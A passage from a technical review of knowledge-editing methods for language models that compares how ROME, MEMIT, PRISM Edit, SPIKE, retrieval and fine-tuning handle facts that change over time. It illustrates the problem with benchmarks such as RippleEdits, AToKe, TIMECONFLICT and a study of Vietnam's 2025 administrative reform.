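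Their Bayesian agent performs revision, not update. It treats each sentence as an observation of a fact that never changes, and counts the edit as many more observations (1,000 in one version). Older sentences that name the old object therefore count as evidence against the new one. This is reasonable for a disputed birthplace, but not when someone remarries, because the older sentences accurately described an earlier time and are not evidence against the second marriage. A Bayesian agent could handle both cases if its model of the world included dates.

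### Facts that depend on the edited one

RippleEdits, the test set by Cohen and colleagues, measures consistency by six criteria. Its main example is an edit that adds an invented sibling for the musician Prince.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The new sibling has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include the new sibling's |
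| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include the new one |
| Subject aliasing | The edit also works with Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | His mother is the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an earlier method called MEND on models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. They counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy was still between 38% and 66%. It was at least 87% on questions that used aliases. Logical generalisation was much harder for well-known subjects. With GPT-J, ROME scored 5.5% on them, compared with 53.8% on randomly chosen subjects. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best overall, and its accuracy on LLaMA was an average of 29 points higher than ROME's.

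These models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The criteria are still useful, although the preservation criterion covers only objects that are true at the same time as the new one, not earlier ones such as Lionel Messi's previous club.

Zhong and colleagues tested models on questions that depend on chains of facts and found an even larger gap between recalling an edited fact and getting its consequences right. After edits that reflected real changes, such as a new head of government, GPT-J recalled every fact ROME had written into it but answered only 0.3% of the chained questions correctly. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 11.3%. MeLLo, their retrieval method, reached 85.9% with the same model when its memory held the edits for one test case at a time, and 30.7% when it held those for all 1,868.

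Dates would make such chains of facts harder to follow. To say who was married to the British prime minister in 2020, a model must identify the prime minister in 2020 and then that person's spouse in 2020. A dated edit to the first fact helps little if the model then retrieves the person's current spouse.

### Vietnam's administrative reform

All these experiments inserted facts artificially. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) instead examined what models had learned from ordinary training about one real event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards (the paper's term for all units at the lowest level) with 3,321. News reports covered the headline figures widely, but a model that has learned them should also change its answers about thousands of addresses.

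Some of these answers follow from the provincial mergers alone. Bình Dương became part of Ho Chi Minh City, so every place that was in Bình Dương is now in Ho Chi Minh City. But a model can learn a ward's new name only from text about that ward or from the official conversion table.

Phan and Nguyen used that table to write 7,995 questions, most of which also include the old answer where it differs. As controls, they sorted the ward questions by whether the province had changed and whether the ward had changed. A smaller set has three versions of each question, one with no cue, one with a date after the reform, and one that mentions the reform. They tested 67 models. A model passed their check for knowledge of the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of a sample of old addresses when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed.

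The models knew the new provinces much better than the new wards. Without any cue, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the successor of all 29 provinces that had merged into a province with another name. For wards with new names, they gave the right successor only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Four other models, including DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5, knew the new province for 68% to 84% of wards but the new ward for at most 4%. Some models often returned empty answers, so their ward scores are lower bounds. Since nobody can deduce a ward's new name from the headline, these scores mostly reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure of inference.

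Asking which province an old address is in is a better test of whether models draw the conclusion. When the question mentioned the reform, eight of the 20 models got every address right. When it didn't, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province for 11% of the addresses or fewer. GPT-6 was one of the 14, although it had named every successor province when asked about the provinces themselves. These models can apply the merger to an address, but usually don't unless the question mentions the reform.

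An old address may prompt an old answer because it names a district that no longer exists. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about ward names used both before and after the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then named the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, so their earlier answers had largely followed the wording of the question. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of the names.

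A date helped most models, and six reached 100%. Phan and Nguyen used a date close to the time of their tests, which a user could supply without knowing when the change happened. An "as of" date in the question worked better than today's date in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). With the date in the system prompt and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. With the date in the question and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models gave no such answers.

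Nine of 11 models gave only the old province at least 88% of the time when the question said "as of January 2025". That answer is correct for that date, but it is weak evidence that the models used the date, since most of them give the old province anyway.

Some models also applied the reform too widely. When the question gave a date or mentioned the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned some wards to a neighbouring province even though the wards' own province had kept its name, and the models' accuracy on such wards fell by 18 to 21 points. Tests of dependent facts need to include controls like these wards, because a model that changes every answer would otherwise score well.

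Knowing about the reform may also help a model use documents from both periods. With old and new passages in the prompt, seven small models that did not know about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with at most 5% for five models that did. Adding dates to the passages reduced the small models' rate by no more than four percentage points. The five models also differed from the small ones in size or provider, so knowledge of the reform may not explain their lower rate.

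### What an edit request would have to state

An edit request needs to specify the new object, whether the edit is a correction or a change, and the date, so that the model can answer correctly for every date. If a relation allows several objects at once, the request should give the full new set, because "Canadian" alone does not show whether "French" still applies.

The date of a change is when the fact changed in the world, which may be long before anyone enters it in a database. A correction to a mutable fact also needs a date, unlike a correction to a birthplace, because the error may cover only part of the record. If a database lists a minister as taking office in 2019 when a predecessor served until 2021, the correction applies only to those two years.

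The same information determines which dependent facts to check. After a correction, anything inferred from the old answer is in doubt for the whole period of the error. After a change, only facts from the date of the change onwards need checking. For example, the address in a Vietnamese contract signed in 2019 is still correct for that time.

If a request doesn't say whether it corrects an error or records a change, the relation is enough to tell in some cases. If the relation is immutable and has only one object, a new answer must be a correction. For mutable relations, a start date for the new object or an end date for the old one is good evidence of a change.

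## Editing the weights when the old answer stays true of the past

Standard weight edits don't record when a fact changed. Suppose a model's training data end in 2024, and a developer uses ROME to change its answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, who took office in January 2025. ROME makes one layer return a new value whenever the model reads the name "United States". The edited model is then likely to also answer "Donald Trump" to "Who was president of the United States in 2023?", a question it answered correctly before the edit.

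A replacement edit like this works for correcting a birthplace, but a change of president needs a dated edit, so that the model outputs Trump for 2025 and Biden for 2023.

### AToKe and METO

*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to treat dated edits formally. It attaches a start and an end date to both the old and the new object. The edited model should give the new object for the later period and still give the old one for the earlier period.

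The AToKe test set contains 8,820 chains of dated facts from the knowledge base YAGO, such as the successive presidents of a country. In each chain, the researchers looked for the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall, then edited the model to add the next one. They also added an invented future fact to the end of every chain, so that later models would have something new to learn. Some test questions specify the years, and others use relative wording such as "in the previous term".

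The proposed remedy, METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective), works on top of an existing editing method. It first queries the model for its current answer. It then writes that answer and the new one as separate edits, each with its dates. Finally, it edits the model to supply the dates, so that "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" continues with "2017 to 2021". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-J after each method alone and then with METO.

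| Method | New answer: alone | With METO | Old answer, years given: alone | With METO | Old answer, relative wording: alone | With METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 83.3 | 1.7 | 30.1 | 0.7 | 30.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 20.3 | 1.6 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 86.4 | 2.2 | 30.3 | 1.2 | 24.3 |

Yin and colleagues put dates in every method's editing prompts, so missing dates cannot explain why the old answers disappeared. METO recovers a fifth to a third of them, but with MEMIT it lowers the score on new answers by 13 points. Nobody tested METO's parts separately, so it is unclear whether the date predictions contribute. Longer histories are even harder to preserve. After a whole chain of edits with ROME, the model gave the right answer for only 0.3% of the earlier periods, or 16% when METO was added.

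Yin and colleagues report no scores for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from editing. *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter filter to AToKe. It kept a chain only if GPT-J answered every version of the question about the old fact correctly and every version about the new fact incorrectly. Only 144 of 8,819 chains passed, so for most of AToKe, GPT-J did not reliably give the old answer even before editing.

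On those 144 chains, accuracy on old answers was 29.9%, compared with 20.3% on the full set. Zhao and colleagues label both scores as results of their own method, but the full-set scores exactly match those for ROME with METO, so both probably come from that combination. If so, even with METO the model lost about 70% of the old answers it had reliably known. Zhao and colleagues point out that 83% of AToKe concerns the teams that athletes play for, so its averages are weak evidence about heads of government.

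### Why two dates share one key

*PRISM Edit* offers an explanation for METO's limited success. ROME and its successors write at the last token of the subject's name, where the input to the edited layer serves as the key. Let $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ be the keys for questions about the later and the earlier date, and let $\Delta W$ be the change to the weights. The difference between the two corrections is $\Delta W(k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}})$, so

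$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \;\le\; \|\Delta W\| \cdot \|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|$$

where $\|\Delta W\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight change can stretch a vector. If the two keys nearly coincide, the edit adds nearly the same thing for both dates, whatever value the editor wanted for each.

A date that follows the name cannot affect the key, so the two keys are identical. When the date comes first, as in "In 2023, the president of the United States was", the keys can differ. The argument then depends on the cosine similarity measured in layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3, the layers being edited, which is at least 0.97.

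A weight change can still separate the two values, because their keys can differ by about a quarter of their length. *PRISM Edit* therefore overstates the problem when it describes it as a geometric limit that no choice of optimizer or objective can overcome. However, the weight change must stretch vectors at least four times as much as an edit that moves a single value by the same distance, and larger weight changes are more likely to damage other facts. The inequality also applies only to the edited layer's output. Later layers still have access to information about the date and may produce two different answers from one shared value.

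There is independent evidence that edits with similar keys interfere with each other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to write two facts into GPT-J, either about the same subject or different ones. When the subject was the same, the two keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often than when the subjects differed. Interference can therefore affect two facts about one person even when neither involves a date.

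### One value for both dates

PRISM Edit, the method, accepts that there is a single value and looks for one that later layers can read differently depending on the date. Let $v_0$ be the unedited vector at the subject's name and $\delta$ the change to it. When a fact has changed once, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda_{\text{old}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \lambda_{\text{bare}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}} + \Omega(\delta)$$

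Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer when $v_0 + \delta$ replaces the vector at the name. Toronto's change of mayor from John Tory to Olivia Chow in 2023 shows what each term does.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is small if the model answers "Olivia Chow" for a date after the change.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ is small if it answers "John Tory" for a date before the change.
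- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}}$ is small if it answers "Olivia Chow" when the prompt has no date.
- $\Omega(\delta)$ penalises large changes and side effects.

The method computes a value with 25 steps of gradient descent, then writes it into the weights with a formula that includes AlphaEdit's null-space projection. It therefore differs from AlphaEdit mainly in how it chooses the value.

The developers set both $\lambda$ weights to 2 after trying several combinations on 100 real changes. With the undated term, the model gave the new answer to undated questions 69% to 78% of the time, compared with 36% to 45% without it. Increasing the weight on the old answer from 1 to 2 helped the model keep that answer, but at a weight of 3 the model began to lose the new one.

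To check that a single value can work for both dates, the researchers patched it into layer 8 of Llama-3, without changing any weights, for 100 altered CounterFact records.

| Vector at the subject's name | New answer for later date | Old answer for earlier date | New answer with no date | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value optimised for all three prompts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Value optimised for the new answer only | 100% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
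| Unedited | 13% | 92% | 10% | 4% |
| Random change of the same size | 19% | 82% | 12% | 2% |

The second and third rows show most clearly what a replacement does to a changed fact, because they include a score from before the edit. Success on the old answer drops from 92% to 2%. The last row shows that merely disturbing the vector does much less harm.

Writing the values into the weights is less reliable than patching them in. After the weights were edited, the model gave both dated answers correctly for only 74 of the 100 records, and for 25 of the 26 failures the value still worked when patched in. *PRISM Edit* attributes most failures to problems in the writing step, such as interference among the 100 simultaneous edits. Scoring may also explain part of the gap, because the patching test probably uses an easier criterion. The unedited model passes on 92% of old answers in that test, but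 names the old answer for only 49% of such records in the larger test described below.

### Results on real changes

The main test used 1,000 real changes from TIMECONFLICT. An answer counted as right only if the generated text contained the correct name. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3 with eight billion parameters.

| Method | New answer for later date | Old answer for earlier date | Both right | New answer with no date |
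|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.8 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |

PRISM Edit gets both answers right nearly twice as often as AlphaEdit, but it still fails on more than 60% of the changes. The unedited model got only 16% of the old answers right, so most of the old answers it gets right after editing were added by the edit rather than preserved. The method needs both the old and new answers, with their dates, as input.

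ROME presumably scored zero because the accumulated edits had broken the model, so its scores aren't evidence of how it handles dates. The researchers applied the edits to one model in batches of 100, and the model also lost the old answers it had known before ROME edited it. In AToKe, where Yin and colleagues edited one fact at a time, ROME was the best method for new answers.

Methods without a concept of time, such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit, received the old and new facts as two separate edits. This gave them more information than an ordinary user would, since a user would have supplied only the new fact. But these methods are poorly suited to such input, because MEMIT's description rules out two objects for the same subject and relation in a batch. If both edits have the same key, the least-squares formula gives a compromise between the two values.

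The two requests also lacked an undated version, which PRISM Edit optimises for. Its lead on undated questions is therefore partly due to the methods having different targets. In the 100-record trial without the undated term, PRISM Edit scored 39% on these questions with its usual weight on the old answer, not far above AlphaEdit's 34%. Giving the other methods a third, undated edit would be a fairer comparison.

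Results on other models vary widely.

| Model | Both right: AlphaEdit | Both right: PRISM Edit | New answer with no date: AlphaEdit | New answer with no date: PRISM Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 19.4 | 37.4 | 34.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 41.2 | 22.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 6.7 | 47.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-J | 95.3 | 97.7 | 48.0 | 91.2 |

The results for GPT-2 XL fit the argument about keys. AlphaEdit produced the new answer for 90% of later dates but the old one for only 7% of earlier dates, although both answers had been edited in. The results for GPT-J don't fit, since two separate AlphaEdit edits gave both right answers 95% of the time. AlphaEdit was still more sensitive to wording there than PRISM Edit. On reworded questions it scored 63% for the new answer and 67% for the old one, compared with over 91% for PRISM Edit. Perhaps the keys for different dates are further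 apart in GPT-J, or later layers can still get the right answer from the compromise value. *PRISM Edit* gives the 0.97 similarity only for Llama-3, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

The test also covers only one current and one earlier answer per subject, mostly dated by year. A single vector might not be able to hold five prime ministers, or a gap such as the novelist's unmarried year between two marriages. None of the six metrics covers unrelated facts, although changing the vector at a person's name could affect everything else the model recalls about that person. At least 60 of the 1,000 records concern awards, degrees or significant events, where a new answer does not make the old one outdated.

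### Storing the new fact beside the weights

Zhao and colleagues avoid the shared key by leaving the original weights alone. Their method, SPIKE, calculates a change to the model's internal vectors at three places in the prompt: the start date, the end date and the subject's name. It stores these changes in a table under the subject, relation and period. For each question, SPIKE looks for a matching subject, then a matching date, then a sufficiently similar relation. If it finds no entry for the exact day, it tries the month and then the year, requiring a closer match on the relation each time. If it finds a match, it adds the stored vectors near the end of the network; otherwise, the original model answers.

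They tested it on GPT-J with MTKE, their own set of dated changes, after applying the filter described above. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the first pair of columns, the dates of the old and new facts are equally precise. In the second pair, one date is more precise than the other, such as a day and a year.

| Method | Same precision: new answer | Old answer | Mixed precision: new answer | Old answer |
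|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND with METO | 81.8 | 21.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 |
| ROME with METO | 91.2 | 19.1 | 92.3 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT with METO | 85.4 | 26.6 | 86.2 | 29.8 |
| SPIKE | 84.4 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 80.7 |

SPIKE's high scores on old answers follow largely from its design. The filter kept only records whose old answer GPT-J already knew, and a question about an earlier date should have no match and go to the unedited model. SPIKE still failed to return 15% to 19% of old answers, which suggests that the matching sometimes fails, perhaps because the broader search by month or year matches the wrong period. The published procedure extracts a date from every question and gives no rule for questions without a date, which are the most common kind.

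These scores are not comparable with PRISM Edit's, because the two papers used different facts, filters and scoring. SPIKE is closer to retrieval than to a weight edit, since it works only while the model is used with the table and the matching procedure.

Results for GRACE, another method that stores edits separately, show that judging dated edits by exact prompts can be misleading. GRACE keeps a list of internal vectors and returns a stored value when a new input is close enough to one of them. In *PRISM Edit*'s test on Llama-3, it got both answers right for 93.5% of real changes, far more than PRISM Edit. But when the questions were reworded or had no date, its scores were identical to those of the unedited model, so it had in effect memorised the test prompts.

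Other methods store dated facts outside the model's original weights. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps them in an external graph. *Engram Injection* (2026) writes them into small matrices added to the model and supplies the current time through a separate input, but does not directly compare this method with ROME or MEMIT.

### What CounterFact tests

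Most research on weight edits relies on CounterFact, which includes facts regardless of whether they could have changed. *PRISM Edit* kept only 6,219 of its records, or 28%, as time-sensitive. The other 72% rewrite relations that *PRISM Edit* did not classify as changing. One such edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux.

For a relation like mother tongue, a replacement edit is the right design, and the test doesn't need questions about the past. But a high CounterFact score is weak evidence that a method can keep a model up to date, because most of the score comes from edits that resemble corrections, except that they replace a true answer with a false one.

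Even the 6,219 records that remain are an imperfect substitute for real changes. In the adapted version, the old answer holds until an invented date, when a false one replaces it. One record has William Hardy Wilson, an Australian architect who died in 1955, becoming a journalist in 2027. After editing with PRISM Edit, Llama-3 gave both answers correctly for 82% of a sample of these records, more than twice the rate on real changes. The unedited model gave the correct old answer for 49% of this set, compared with 16% for real changes, which probably explains part of the gap.

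Even when an edit corrects an error, a passing score may show only that the model produces the new word after a certain phrase, not that it treats the corresponding statement as true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked the model to judge edited facts as true or false, such as the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. Accuracy on this check was well below the success rate on the original prompts.

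Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, also extended CounterFact, in their case to edits of relations. They observe that an event can change a relation instead of an object. When Parag Agrawal succeeded Jack Dorsey at Twitter in 2021, Dorsey went from chief executive to former chief executive. An editor might try to preserve the past by making that change explicit. But when Wei and colleagues used ROME to edit relations in GPT-J, the edits succeeded on every question about the relation but on only 31% of the questions asking for the object. Marking Dorsey as "former" would therefore probably not lead the model to name Agrawal.

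### Whether mutable facts are easier to edit

MuLan and *DYNAMICQA* supplied new facts through the prompt, so neither shows whether weight edits succeed more often on mutable relations. No published experiment appears to compare the two kinds of relation directly. Meng and colleagues came close in an appendix to the MEMIT paper, where they edited facts from two relations in one batch. One of their four pairs combined citizenship, which MuLan classes as immutable, with work location, which it classes as mutable. But they chose the pairs to vary the types of subject and object, and found only that a mixed batch performs at about the average of the two relations edited separately.

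Comparing scores from different test sets does not establish whether real changes are harder to edit into a model. In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked models about 130 facts that change, such as presidents, athletes' teams and chief executives, and then edited the outdated answers. ROME scored 11% on GPT-J, whereas Wei and colleagues report over 99% for the same method and model on CounterFact. The two scores are not comparable, because CounterFact requires only that the new object become more probable than the old one, while Mousavi and colleagues checked the model's answers after dozens of edits. Their results also varied greatly between models, with MEMIT scoring 83% on GPT-J, 77% on Llama-2-Chat and 0% on Mistral, which no longer produced any meaningful text.

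Indirect evidence comes from research on how surprising an edit is. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, call a new fact perplexing if the model gives it a low probability before the edit. They compared two quantities for 2,000 CounterFact edits, where $o^*$ is the new object:

$$\text{perplexingness} = -\log P_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s, r), \qquad \text{ineffectiveness} = -\log P_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s, r)$$

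The table shows the correlation between them. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations are positive, so edits tend to work less well when the new answer is less likely. For ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J, the largest of the three models, this relationship explains less than 1% of the variation in how well edits work. Ge and colleagues found no such link for the probability of the old answer. This is some evidence against the idea that strongly held facts are harder to edit, which is one reason to expect immutable facts to be harder to edit.

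TIMECONFLICT has a second version that allows a better-controlled comparison. It replaces the real successor with a random object from the same relation and leaves the subject, relation and dates unchanged. In Toronto's case, the footballer Thomas Müller becomes mayor instead of Olivia Chow. With MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer for 51% of real successors and 31% of random ones. GPT-J came out in 2021, before any of these changes, so remembering the real successors cannot explain the difference. Plausible answers seem to be easier to edit into the model. With PRISM Edit, the gap in GPT-J almost disappears, with 99.1% for real successors and 98.7% for random ones.

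Mutable facts may not be easier to edit, even though a new employer is less surprising than a new birthplace, because surprise also depends on how many answers are possible. There are thousands of potential head coaches, and a model may never have seen the new one's name, so the correct update can start with a tiny probability. A false mother tongue competes with only a few dozen common languages. Judged by perplexingness alone, many immutable relations could be easier to edit than mutable ones.

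Popularity would also distort a simple comparison. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* that edits to facts about better-known things are less likely to survive rewording. MuLan's immutable facts have better-known subjects than its mutable ones, so mutable facts could appear easier to edit for that reason alone.

Ma and colleagues also show that success on the editing prompt is a poor measure of any difference between mutable and immutable facts. ROME and MEMIT both reached 99.9% on it with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so neither kind of fact could have scored much higher than the other. When a user questioned the new answer, accuracy fell to 17% for ROME and 24% for MEMIT. In another experiment, GPT-4 played a user and chatted with Llama-2-Chat about topics related to 50 false facts that MEMIT had successfully inserted. Llama-2-Chat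 went back to its original answer in 38% of the conversations.

Edits that reflect real changes might hold up better in conversation than counterfactual ones. After an edit that makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, nearly everything else the model has learned about the novel still points to Stephen King. An edit recording that Trump took office in 2025 would not conflict with what the model has learned about Biden's presidency. The 50 edits in the conversations were all counterfactual, so they cannot show whether this compatibility helps.

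CounterFact already contains both mutable and immutable relations, so researchers could start by breaking down existing results by relation. They would need to match the edits on the subject's popularity, the type of object and the new answer's initial probability, and to score them on reworded questions and in conversation. For mutable relations, they would also need to ask the edited model about the past, because an edit may succeed on every present-day question by erasing an old answer that is still true of the past.

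## Fine-tuning, retrieval and the choice of what to refresh

A weight edit needs a list of facts to change. A year of news contains thousands of changed facts, and nobody has listed most of them. Developers can instead continue training on the new text, or leave the weights unchanged and put the text in a retrieval system. Both methods have to replace some answers and add others without changing the rest.

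### Training on dated text

Dhingra and colleagues proposed keeping old and new answers apart during training by putting the year of publication in front of each text, as in "year: 2018". They continued training T5, an early Google language model, on a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version with the years and another on the same articles without them. They also trained nine separate models on one year each.

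On questions about facts that change, the dated version had an F1 of 29.6 for those years, compared with 28.1 for the undated one. The gain is small, but the undated version's errors fit the averaging described earlier. For the British prime minister in 2011, the undated version output Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the dated version output David Cameron. The undated version did well on long-lasting answers and badly on those that had lasted less than five years. The single-year models showed the opposite pattern.

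Dates helped more when the researchers updated the models with articles from 2019. When half of the training examples came from 2019 and half from earlier years, the dated version needed 10,000 further steps to match a model retrained on all the years for 300,000 steps. Its scores for 2010 to 2018 hardly fell. The undated version also learned from the new articles but lost accuracy on the earlier years. Training on 2019 articles alone made the models forget older facts.

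The publication year is only a rough guide to when a fact was true, since articles also describe past and planned events. No version could predict changes that came after its training data. However, in a small test of 86 handwritten questions, the dated version's certainty about future years fell fastest for facts that change often, such as the host city of the next NBA All-Star Game. It stayed nearly as certain about landmarks for the first few years.

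### Measuring what an update forgets

A single accuracy score can hide the loss of stable facts behind gains on new ones. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides its test facts into three groups. Invariant facts appear in the original training text and cannot conflict with the new text. Updated facts have different answers in the two texts, and new facts appear only in the new text. The test sets contain 17,474 invariant facts from 28 hand-picked relations, 924 updated facts and 797 new ones, plus a larger, easier set of new facts.

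Their definition of "invariant" also includes facts with a fixed date, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010. Under this definition, a model that learns his new club but forgets his 2010 club has lost something it should have kept. But because the researchers chose the test facts by relation, the invariant set probably tests birthplaces more than past employers.

To compare training methods, Jang and colleagues divide what a model forgets by what it gains. For a single update, with $I$, $U$ and $N$ as the scores on invariant, updated and new facts, the ratio is

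$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\max(0,\; I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}})}{\max(0,\; U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) + \max(0,\; N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the model forgot nothing. The paper describes the ratio as the number of invariant facts lost for each fact gained, but it compares scores, not numbers of facts. Suppose a model loses 6 percentage points on invariant facts and gains 4 on updated facts and 8 on new ones. The ratio is 0.5, which by that description would mean one fact lost for every two gained, but in these test sets the model has lost about 1,050 facts and gained about 100. A developer should look at the three scores separately.

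Researchers found that repeated passes over the same new text were a major cause of forgetting. The methods that caused the least forgetting relative to how much the model learned mostly added new parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which required more memory.

### Half a million Wikidata edits

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared weight edits, fine-tuning and retrieval on a much larger scale. Their test set, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs based on differences between Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024. They applied the pairs in eight chronological batches to five models with seven or eight billion parameters.

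ROME and MEMIT broke the models within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edits in a separate set of weights and selects which set to use for each question, avoided this collapse. But its accuracy fell steadily over the first 10,000 edits until it was no better than the unedited model's.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, incorporated new facts well for about the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then fell to its original level or below. Interpolating between the old and newly trained matrices after each batch slowed learning at first but made it much more stable. After about 100,000 updates, this version outperformed plain LoRA and all the weight-editing methods.

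Retrieval did best by a wide margin. The system stored every question with its answer and put the two closest matches in the prompt. It answered the original questions almost perfectly because the store contained them word for word. It scored 79% on rewordings and 66% on questions rewritten in the style of a pirate, a detective or another character. Searching at most doubled the time needed to answer. Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two facts, because the search found both facts only 10% of the time.

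WikiBigEdit tests how well a model absorbs a large number of facts, but it is a weak test of how the model handles facts that change. Its questions include who advised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, and which continent Krasnodar is on. Neither answer can have changed in 2024, so Wikidata editors must have been filling gaps or making corrections. Only 10,409 of the question-answer pairs, about 2%, have a date. None of the tests requires the answer that an update replaced, so a method that erased every earlier answer would not score lower for it.

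### Two years of dated changes

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested whether models keep earlier answers. They collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 in ten areas, including corporate leadership, sports transfers and economic indicators. The three models they used, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1 8B, are old by current standards, but all have knowledge cutoffs before 2024, so the facts were new to them.

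The questions fall into five groups. The first has 111 questions about the time before 2024, such as who was the richest person in the world in March 2014. Another 513 ask about one date in the new period, 218 require facts from several dates, and 59 require facts about several subjects. The last group has 817 general questions from an existing test of truthfulness, to check for damage. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Llama-3.1.

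| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Simple retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 6 | 65 | 47 | 32 | 48 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 | 51 |

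With fine-tuning, the model learned most of the dated facts but lost 12 of the 51 earlier answers it had known. It also failed to combine what it had learned. A model that can name the richest person on a given day often can't list everyone who was the richest at some point in 2024.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with weight edits by asking a model who the richest person was on five dates. The title passed from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, then to Jeff Bezos, back to Arnault and back to Musk between January and June 2024. After sequential edits with WISE, the model answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates, which is right for only two. They conclude that later edits overwrote earlier ones.

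Another possible explanation is that WISE's edits had little effect. WISE scored 11% on questions about one date, the same as no editing, and the unedited model may have given the same five answers because Musk already held the title at the start of 2024. Comparing the answers before and after editing would show whether the edits changed them. ROME and MEMIT provide better evidence of interference, because they made the model worse on both old and new questions.

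Simple retrieval did badly on questions about the past because the researchers stored only facts from 2024 and 2025 and instructed the model to answer using only the retrieved facts. For a question about Bill Gates in March 2014, this instruction kept the model from using what it had learned about him in training.

Chronos, the researchers' own system, has the model recall relevant facts from before 2024 and arranges them with the retrieved ones by date. On past questions, GPT-4o scored 64% with the full system, 6% without the recall step, and 61% with no retrieval at all. Much of Chronos's lead over simple retrieval on these questions therefore comes from letting the model use its memory. A fairer comparison would be with a simple retrieval system whose prompt also allowed this.

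### Repeated updates to the same fact

Fine-tuning a model on a new answer does not always remove the old one, which can return when training continues. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on CounterFact and then on a second set of facts. After the second round, an old answer that the first round had replaced returned in 11% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 17% for Qwen3-4B.

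Their method, CoRSA, tries to prevent this. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, and let $\gamma$ be its value after training. If later training changes the adapter's weights by $\Delta$, the new answer is certain to stay ahead as long as

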